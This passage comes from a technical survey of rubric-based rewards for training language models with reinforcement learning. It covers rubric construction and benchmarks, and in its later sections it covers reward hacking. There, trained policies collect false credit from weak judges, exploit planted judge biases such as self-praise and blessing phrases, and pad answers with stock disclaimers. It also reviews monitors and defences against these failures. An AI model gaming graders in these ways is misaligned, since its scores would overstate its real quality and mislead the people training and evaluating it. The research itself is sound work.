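| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
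| FollowBench, every constraint met | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 36.2 | 37.1 | 33.4 | 41.5 |

The checklist did best on the first three tests, which measure whether answers meet stated requirements. Skywork did better on the last two, which use general requests, and won by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The paper's title is therefore too broad, since checklists beat reward models at teaching a policy to do what the prompt says but lost to at least one of them on general quality. In the writing tests, reward models similarly recognised missing requirements far more reliably than dull prose.

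The comparison with the plain judge is more striking, because the same model did the grading both times. Without a checklist, its choices made the policy worse on all five tests. One example suggests why. Asked to score translations of a greeting into Spanish, the plain judge gave 100 both to a correct translation and to a string of fragments from several languages. With a checklist that asked whether the translation was complete and accurate, the judge gave 95 and 0. (The program attached to that checklist gave both answers 100, so the judge's score was what separated them.)

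Skywork also picked the preferred answer more often than the checklist did on the hard chat pairs of RewardBench, a standard test set (90% vs. 81%), but the policy trained with it was worse at following constraints. As in the story-writing experiments, accuracy on fixed pairs poorly predicted the results of training.

### Repairing the weak points of a rubric

A rubric can list every requirement of a prompt and still miss how the answer works as a whole. It can also waste a language model's judgement on things a program could count. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* addresses both problems by combining three scores. A judge marks each criterion of the rubric as met, partly met or not met, which gives a weighted average $s_r$. Programs check the explicit constraints, and $s_c$ is the share that the answer passes. The judge also gives the whole answer a mark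 out of 10, which becomes $s_g$ after division by 10. When the prompt has constraints that code can check, the reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha\,s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

where α sets the weight of the overall mark and shrinks during training. Because $s_c$ counts as much as the entire rubric, a prompt with a single word limit gives that limit a third of the reward when α is 1, and more as α falls. For the two-day trip, a word limit could then outweigh everything the rubric asks about pace and directions.

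Training with this reward raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 83.4 to 86.5 on IFEval and from 59.4 to 79.8 on a creative-writing test. Pyatkin and colleagues had found a trade-off between these two kinds of result when they trained on programmatic checks alone. The three-part reward also improved judging: a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 66.3% on RewardBench 2 when it judged alone and 78.1% with the reward. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics, so some of that improvement may come from GPT-5's better understanding of the prompts.

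Another weakness of absolute marks is that good answers often tie. If two plans for the trip meet every criterion, both score 14/14 and the comparison gives GRPO no training signal, even if one of them allows only two minutes to change trams. OpenRS, which *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* describes as the most closely related method, has the judge write criteria after seeing a pair of answers, so that the criteria can reflect how the two differ. But the criteria can then change from one pair to the next. Plan A might beat plan B on lunch, B might beat C on directions, and C might beat A on price, which leaves no best plan. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* avoids this by fixing the criteria before the policy writes anything.

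Rezaei and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their method, OnlineRubrics, starts from a fixed rubric written by people and adds criteria during training. At each step, o3-mini compares the current policy's eight answers to a prompt with eight from an earlier version of the policy. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria, and removes duplicates, usually leaving about eight new criteria. All the answers to that prompt are then scored on the enlarged rubric.

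The argument for this is a short piece of algebra. Suppose the true reward U is a weighted sum over every criterion that matters, and the rubric's reward R leaves some of them out. Each $c_j$ is 0 or 1, so

$$|U - R| = \Big|\sum_{j\ \text{missing}} w_j\,c_j\Big| \;\le\; \sum_{j\ \text{missing}} |w_j|$$

Rezaei and colleagues use this to show that the error in a training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. If the padding criterion is the only one missing from the trip rubric, that total is 4, and adding that criterion lowers the limit on the error to 0. But the limit falls only when the new criteria matter, and an irrelevant criterion from o3-mini adds error.

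The added criteria helped, but nearly all of the improvement on AlpacaEval came with longer answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model won 30.0% of comparisons on that test before training, 46.4% after training on the fixed human rubrics, and 55.0% after training with OnlineRubrics. After correction for answer length, the figures are 28.2%, 28.0% and 30.4%. On the researchers' own set of everyday requests, the win rate was 62.2% with fixed rubrics and 68.2% with OnlineRubrics, without a length correction. Many of the added criteria concerned practicality, real-world feasibility and organisation, which suggests that the people who wrote the original rubrics tended to leave these qualities out.

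Developers can also adjust the criteria's weights. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a method from exam design, in which each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, meaning how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. In the standard form, a candidate of ability θ passes with probability σ(a(θ − b)). Applied to a rubric, the method can distinguish a criterion that nearly every answer meets from one that separates good answers from average ones. The best version averaged 1.7 points more than ordinary GRPO. The typical answer was also 11% to 48% shorter, depending on the policy, so padding doesn't explain the gain.

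### Stating the standard in a sentence

Writing a rubric for each prompt is a lot of work when a developer just wants every answer to be brief or free of jargon. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that takes a principle, such as "answers should be brief", as part of its input. The developer can then change the standard by editing a sentence, whereas an ordinary reward model would need new preference data and more training.

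One method uses 200 written principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, 150 of them for training. A model takes a principle, the prompt and a group of answers as input, reasons about them, and then scores and ranks the answers. Scoring the group at once avoids the many comparisons that a pairwise judge would need.

On the other 50 principles, the 8-billion-parameter model ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 82.5% for GPT-4.1. A version trained and tested without the principles reached 67.4%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. This means that many pairs had an answer that was better by almost any standard, and the correct order depended on the principle in only some of them. The labels came from the consensus of four language models, and two people checked each ranking. GPT-4.1 was one of the four, which probably raised its score.

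A stated principle can also correct a known bias. RM-Bench includes hard pairs in which one answer is short and correct and the other is longer, better formatted and wrong. When instructed to put accuracy above presentation and length, RewardAnything picked the correct answer in 84.4% of these pairs. GPT-4.1 picked it in 69.5% with the same instruction, so stating the principle wasn't enough unless the model had also learned to follow it.

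In practice, developers appear to combine these methods. DeepSeek-V4 uses both rubrics and programmatic checks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* cites 2026 technical reports from DeepSeek and from Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, as signs that rubrics, generative reward models and programmatic rewards are useful in large-scale training.

### Who writes the rubric?

Physicians are expensive, so most of these methods have a language model write the criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much accuracy this loses. Its 1,147 preference pairs come from existing test sets and cover chat, coding, science, safety and instruction following. For each prompt, two expert annotators independently wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions.

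Seven language models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human one. These are the accuracies for four of them, in percent:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

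In all seven comparisons, accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubrics, and in most it was about 27 points higher. The judges were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the criteria. Two human annotators also judged 100 of the pairs, and they were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics but only 61% of the time with rubrics that Gemini had written.

The model-written rubrics tended to contain the wrong criteria. The best of five generation methods recovered 54% of the human criteria, and with most of the methods about 70% of the items matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call these items hallucinated, though some may be sensible criteria that the annotators didn't think of. One prompt asks for Java code that converts any SQL query into the format of MongoDB, another database, and handles "all the cases". The human rubric requires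 the answer to say that this is unrealistic and to state which cases it covers. The model's rubric requires particular software libraries and is written as if the task can be done, so it favours an answer that falsely claims to be complete over an honest one.

A rubric for the two-day trip could fail to judge feasibility in the same way. If the traveller asks to see twelve museums, a model might write one criterion for each museum and none for whether the plan is possible. Zhang and colleagues give the similar example of a walking tour for elderly visitors, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody mentions them.

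GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of four. Gemini 3 Flash reached 58% with its own full rubric, but 75% with only two human criteria per prompt and 85% with up to eight.

The researchers chose misleading pairs of answers, so the 27-point gap doesn't show the usual loss from relying on a model-written rubric. They looked for prompts with several requirements, cases where a plausible conclusion could hide flawed reasoning, and pairs in which the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident. This is why some judges scored below 50% without a rubric. The test is still relevant because a policy in training learns to produce long and confident answers, but most pairs of answers aren't so deceptive.

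The senior reviewer also removed subjective and ambiguous criteria from the human rubrics, so the gap concerns requirements that experts could agree on once someone had pointed them out. RubricBench can't be used to determine whether a person would write a better criterion for "unhurried" than a model would.

Training experiments have found smaller differences. In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, policies trained on model-written rubrics scored slightly higher than those trained on physicians' rubrics when the model writing the rubrics had a reference answer, and about three points lower when it didn't. Rezaei and colleagues found that human rubrics did better than o3-mini's on seven of nine measures. The win rate on everyday requests was 62% with human rubrics and 53% with o3-mini's, though the score on the human criteria differed by only about two points. These scores aren't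 on the same scale as accuracy on pairs, but they suggest that a policy can learn a good deal from a rubric with gaps, as long as it isn't yet producing answers that exploit those gaps.

How a model writes the rubric matters too. The checklist researchers' method shows the model several flawed answers before it writes a checklist, and they compared this with simply asking for one. On FollowBench, the policy met every constraint 75.3% of the time with their method and 72.8% with the simpler one. Seeing real mistakes probably helps here, as in OnlineRubrics, because a model is better at describing a fault in front of it than at predicting one.

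### Learning criteria from preference pairs

One response to the gap is to train the rubric writer. Rubric-ARM does this with reinforcement learning, training the writer and a judge in turns so that each adapts to the other. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, tested it on RubricBench, where it scored 48.6%, or 52.0% with a stronger judge. The stronger judge scored 55.2% without any rubric, so the trained writer's criteria made it slightly worse on this benchmark.

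Sun and colleagues think that models write poor rubrics because they describe good answers in general. "Clear" and "complete" apply to nearly every decent answer and don't help a judge choose between two of them. Their own method gives a model pairs of answers with known preferences and asks which criterion tells the two apart. The results go into a shared bank of criteria. To compare answers A and B, a judge considers each criterion i and produces a number $z_i$. It is 1 if only A meets the criterion, −1 if only B does and 0 if they are level, plus or minus 0.25 for whichever the judge thinks does better on it. The total is

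$$F(A, B) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i(A, B)$$

where $w_i$ is the general importance of the criterion and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to the prompt x. A positive total means that A wins. A small network learns the relevance, so that a criterion about code counts for nothing in a question about travel. After each of the first two rounds of training, the method collects the pairs it got wrong or nearly wrong, creates further difficult ones, and looks for new criteria that would settle them. When it judges a new pair, it uses only the six criteria that matter most for the prompt.

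With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the judge, this method reached 82.8% on RubricBench. The same judge scored 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself and 83.1% with human rubrics, so the method reduced the gap with human rubrics from 24.1 points to 0.3. On safety, a gap of about nine points remained because the human rubrics had better criteria for when a model should refuse.

The result is impressive but may not carry over to other data. The method learned from about 36,600 pairs in HelpSteer3, also a source of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed examples that shared long runs of words with the test, but the remaining pairs come from the same project and probably reflect similar ideas of what makes a good answer. Testing the bank on difficult pairs from an unrelated source, with new human rubrics, would show how much of the gap it closes in general.

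Support Vector Rubrics fits its weights by minimising log(1 + e^(−F)) for each pair, with the preferred answer as A. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with F as the difference in reward, so the method is a reward model whose reasons people can read. It also has the same problem as a scalar reward model, in that its weights will reflect pooled choices if the prompts don't say who was asking. A developer could at least see which criteria had the most weight, and change them.

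### Rubrics without human labels

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, published in October, do without preference labels. They collect five answers from a strong model and three from a weaker one, and assume that the strong model's answers are usually better. For each criterion c, they calculate

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of the strong model} - \text{pass rate of the weaker model}$$

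If the strong model's answers pass a criterion 80% of the time and the weaker model's answers pass it 30% of the time, the criterion's e is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so it separates the two models well. The method drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria have the highest average e.

The method then checks the rubric for gaps. One step checks that it covers every requirement in the prompt. In another, a model writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric might miss, and a reviewer (also a language model) that hasn't seen the rubric points out their faults. In a third, a model writes an answer that meets every criterion, and the reviewer lists what is still missing. The faults and omissions become new criteria. Finally, the method deletes any criterion with an e below −0.1 and any that an evasive answer could satisfy.

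On tests with expert-written rubrics, the answer rankings produced by Rubricon's rubrics matched those produced by the experts' rubrics 9% better than the best competing method's did. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model trained on Rubricon's rubrics scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than one trained on rubrics from RRD, a method that repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones. These gains are modest, but the method needs no new human labels and can improve as better models become available to write the criteria.

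The assumption about strong and weak models is reasonable for medical facts but riskier for style. Suppose the strong model pads its travel plans more often than the weak one. The criterion "The plan isn't padded" would then have a negative e, and Rubricon would delete it from the trip rubric, where it had kept the short plan ahead.

Tkachenko and colleagues also advise leaving out subjective criteria that a simple judge can't mark reliably, which keeps noise out of the reward. The human annotators in OnlineRubrics similarly wrote only objective criteria. For the traveller who hates rushing, such a rubric could include "leaves an hour for lunch" and "has no more than three sights a day", but not "feels unhurried".

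## What goes wrong when a model is trained against a rubric?

Even when every criterion is as concrete as "leaves an hour for lunch", a policy can raise its score without writing better plans. The judge may credit a lunch break that the plan doesn't contain. Or it may mark every criterion correctly while the plans get worse in a way that no criterion covers, as when the rubric for the city trip had nothing about padding. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies these failures separately. A better judge can prevent false credit but can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric.

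### Credit for criteria that weren't met

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training. On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

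To follow judge errors over time, the researchers tested the policy every 25 training steps and looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. For each criterion k of each test prompt, let $N_k$ be 1 if the judge credits it now but didn't at the previous test, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members say it isn't met. With $w_k$ as the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

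$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

If the judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 20, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 8 of that, the rate of false credits is 40%. The measure is cautious because a credit counts as false only if every panel member rejects it.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
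| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two thirds of the new credit went to criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. That share would also rise if real improvement stopped, which seems to be part of what happened. The reward calculated from the panel's marks rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and then stopped improving, while the training judge's reward kept rising.

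The policy also got worse on HealthBench, the medical test with physicians' rubrics, later in training. Its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem when trained with the weak judge. They also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

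The rates for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, may overstate its errors. Medical and science experts had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject, and the judge matched them about as well as the panel members did, so the panel isn't obviously right when it disagrees with the judge. GPT-4o-mini matched the experts less well, so the difference between the judges is more certain than either judge's exact rate. Each combination of subject and judge had only one training run, but the difference appeared in both subjects.

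The researchers collected 53,447 false credits, had GPT-5.4 describe what the judge had overlooked in each, and sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. Applied to the city trip, the errors would look like this:

- The judge accepts part of a compound criterion (36% of cases). The criterion is "leaves an hour for lunch and names a restaurant", and the plan leaves the hour but names no restaurant.
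- The judge infers something the answer never states (35%). The criterion is "says that the palace is closed on Mondays", and the plan merely puts the palace on Saturday.
- The judge matches the topic and not the claim (29%). The criterion is "says that the last tram back leaves at 23:10", and the plan advises the traveller to check the evening trams.

The judge's instructions already said to give credit only if every part of a criterion was met, so repeating that probably wouldn't help much. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria into separate items should therefore help with either judge.

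### Planting a bias in the judge

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the biases themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

$$r = s + \alpha\,b$$

where s is an ordinary rubric score, and b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The bonus α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular layout. Because the researchers record s separately, they can see when the policy collects the bonus without improving the rest of its score.

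For each feature, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two kinds of task, health questions and instruction following. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. The researchers dated the start of the exploitation to the first training step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers that show the feature passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common step.

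| Task | Planted preference | Exploitation starts at step | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures whether good answers tended to have the feature during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means the feature was equally common in good and poor answers, and a lower value means it was more common in poor ones. Within each task, the policy exploited features with higher ratios sooner, though six runs are too few to be sure of the pattern. This may be because rewarding good answers also reinforces the features that tend to accompany them. Good travel plans probably have tidy headings from the start, for example, so a policy might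 exploit a judge's bias toward headings long before it learned to praise its own work.

The policy showed no exploitation in two settings: blessings in instruction following, and the special layout in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced these features there, and that longer training might have changed the result. Their explanation fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy sometimes shows.

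Exploitation also reduced the policy's real ability. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A general test didn't always reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the policy that had learned self-praise on the instruction task scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the one trained without a bias. The researchers think the Arena-Hard judge may have rewarded the learned habits, so relying on a single held-out judge may hide this kind of damage.

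They also built an agent that reads the training logs, without seeing the separate bonus, and estimates when exploitation began. The best version's estimate was within 16 steps in five of the six runs. It was 82 steps late in the other, though still within the range that the different thresholds gave. Simpler monitors that checked the logs one step at a time missed exploitation in three of the six runs. Because the agent compares early answers with late ones, the test shows that it can estimate the start of exploitation afterwards, but doesn't show whether it could warn a developer in time.

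### When the marks are right and the answers are worse

In the runs with the strong judge, false credit was much less common, but the answers still seemed to get worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy from one such run with the untrained model on 500 prompts. A panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. The published counts, which leave out ties, give about 86% and 82%. On 304 of the 432 prompts without a tie, the panel chose the trained model when it used the rubric and the untrained model when it didn't.

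The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics. The last column shows the result of the same comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
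| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The size of the effect depends on the referees, all of which are language models. They had instructions to count false claims and to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. That is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers, and no people compared the two models' answers. The effect was also much weaker in the HealthBench repeat, where the panel preferred the untrained model on about 57% of prompts without a tie. Answers on those prompts grew to 1.7 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times on the main set.

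The proposed cause is that rubrics mostly reward an answer for what it includes. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Presence criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms", carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which ask whether an answer is free of errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. This imbalance is understandable, since a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should include but not every way an answer could be misleading or bloated.

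During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 26% to 60%, which a policy can achieve by adding a stock sentence to every answer. Criteria about style and communication, including clear language a layperson can follow, improved by only six points.

This evidence is correlational. The researchers followed the same prompts through eight stages of training. When an answer met more presence criteria than was usual for its prompt, it also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of incorrect claims hardly changed, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims. But nearly everything about an answer changes during training, so these correlations don't establish that the rubric's balance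 caused the increases in length and errors. Testing that would require training on the same prompts with a differently balanced rubric.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran a test of this kind with the same dataset and 7-billion-parameter model. After ordinary rubric training, a referee without the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on only 3.1% of medical prompts. Giving the absence criteria more weight raised this to 8.5%. Instead adding two general criteria to every rubric, requiring each part of the answer to be necessary and each claim to be correct, raised it to 4.3%. The balance of weights therefore can't be the whole explanation. One possible reason is that when all the answers in a GRPO group are padded, they all fail a criterion against padding, so its weight makes no difference.

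### Dropping criteria at random

A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary may get credit for "well organised" on every prompt, at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make such tricks less reliable. At each step, their method leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three. The judge scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

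Suppose that criterion k puts an answer $d_k$ points ahead of its group's average, and that the method drops each criterion with probability f. The answer's total lead then has the following mean and variance:

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k d_k \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 2, but the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The first loses its whole lead half the time, while the second loses it only one time in sixteen. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a noisier reward than a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

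They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, as the held-out judge. The table gives the held-out judge's average score, in percent, late in training (steps 400 to 600).

| Policy | Test | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
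| 4B | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains on ResearchQA, a test of research questions, are fairly convincing for the 8-billion-parameter policy, but the medical gains are too small to trust. The 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria dropped scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 when the researchers repeated it, which erased its whole advantage. They did not repeat any other dropout setting.

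Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 67.5% without dropout and fell to about 46% by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53%. The peaks are close, and on the medical test they are almost identical, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical score than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task.

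Some rubrics state the same requirement in several ways, so when one copy is dropped, another can keep rewarding the same trick. If a requirement appears twice and each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both copies disappear only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of test and policy size. The 2.8-point lead came from one of two pairs of runs with the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. In the other pair, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

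Dropout addresses judge errors but not omissions from the rubric. If the full rubric doesn't cover padding, no random part of it will either.

Another way to reduce false credit is to use the judge less. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. When a criterion has a checkable answer, a language model only extracts the relevant value from the policy's answer, without seeing the correct one, and a program compares that value with the correct answer. On answers written to fool the scorer, this method gave false credit 18.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% when the language model made the comparison.

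### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Ryu and colleagues address omission by scoring everything the policy writes, not only the parts a criterion asks for. They treat the ordinary rubric score as recall, the weighted share of the wanted content that an answer covers. Their reward, FORK, adds precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are necessary and factually correct.

A judge decides whether each sentence is correct. To measure necessity, the method divides one unit of credit per criterion equally among the sentences that help to meet it. If three sentences in a travel plan all give the lunch time, each gets a third of a unit. A sentence that helps to meet several criteria gets credit from each. The judge then sets a threshold for the answer, and sentences with less credit than that count as unnecessary.

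The reward combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With β = 1, a long plan that covers 80% of the rubric with 40% precision scores 0.53, while a shorter plan that covers 70% with 90% precision scores 0.79. If only coverage counted, the long plan would score higher. A β above 1 gives more weight to coverage.

These are the medical results, with GPT-5.4 as the held-out judge. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge, without the rubric, preferred the trained model's response to the untrained model's.

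| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length in characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

OnlineRubrics, which adds criteria during training, made little difference to answer length. FORK kept most of the gain in coverage, and its answers were less than half as long as those from the ordinary reward. With β at 1.25, recall was 35.8, the same as with ordinary rubric training, and precision was 49.0. In science, the win rate rose from 38.6% to 61.5%. The gain was smaller there because ordinary rubric training had done less harm.

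A much simpler reward, shown in the "overall preference" row, came close. The training judge compared each answer with one from the untrained model, considering coverage, necessity and correctness together, and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The resulting policy won 65.4% of comparisons, though it covered less of the rubric. FORK's advantage is therefore mainly that it keeps more of the requested content. The referee judged conciseness and correctness, following instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues had used, so both rewards trained the policy on qualities that the referee was told to value. With different instructions, FORK still won 84.8% of medical comparisons and the overall preference reward won 80.8%.

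Because FORK uses the rubric to define what is necessary, it can also reduce the policy's reward for including useful content that the rubric omits. If the traveller's rubric has no criterion for rest, a sentence suggesting a quiet café between two museums earns no credit and counts as padding, although it is exactly what someone who hates rushing needs. The method can correct for missing penalties, but it may make a missing positive criterion more harmful. The judge is also least reliable at assessing necessity. When it was asked directly whether sentences were necessary, its judgements had a correlation of only 0.53 with those of a group of stronger models, compared with 0.70 for correctness. The credit system is meant to make up for this, and in a test on 40 answers it identified removable sentences better than the judge did when asked directly.

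### Attacking the rubric before training

Training can exploit gaps in a rubric, so developers would rather find them beforehand. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, RubricArmor, that uses a language model to search for these gaps. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only whether the answer names Paris, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

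In each round of the method, an attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but still fail the task, and describes the fault. A judge marks the answer against the rubric. If the answer gets full marks, a second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious. If it is, a repair model changes the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the change preserves the other valid criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. Rubricon also uses deliberately bad answers, but this method repairs the rubric only after an answer has passed it.

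On nine sets of preference pairs, rubrics written directly by a language model picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, and the best competing method reached 74.0%. Accuracy was lower when the attacker didn't write out deliberately bad answers. It was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but didn't try to make them bad. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the improvement there came mostly from better criteria rather than more of them.

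Most of the nine sets cover mathematics, code, knowledge or reasoning, where the worse answer is usually wrong. On the general chat set, the score rose from 64.4% to 68.5%. The method makes a repair only if the second judge confirms the attacker's claim. An attacker can prove that Paris isn't in Asia, but the second judge would find it harder to confirm that a Saturday with three sights feels rushed.

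The researchers also trained three small policies on 2,000 real chatbot requests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model won 28.9% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 before training, 30.2% after training with directly written rubrics, and 33.6% with repaired ones. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. The researchers call this "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking, which is fair because they didn't track false credit or compare the reward with a held-out judge during training.

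RubricArmor mainly addresses omissions and vague wording in rubrics, but it may also reduce judge errors. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, repaired rubrics raised accuracy on one group of tests from 63.4% to 71.5%. The repaired criteria state the facts the judge needs, so a weak judge has less to work out.

### Stopping in time

A developer can also accept that the reward will eventually mislead, and keep the policy from earlier in training. The training judge's score can't show when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, that score was highest at or near the end, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. A held-out judge can show when to stop, but a strong one is expensive to run throughout training.

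Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge at all. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the same policy would find each answer y with only the prompt x, and compare this with its probability when the rubric C is also there. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

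$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\,\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\,\big]$$

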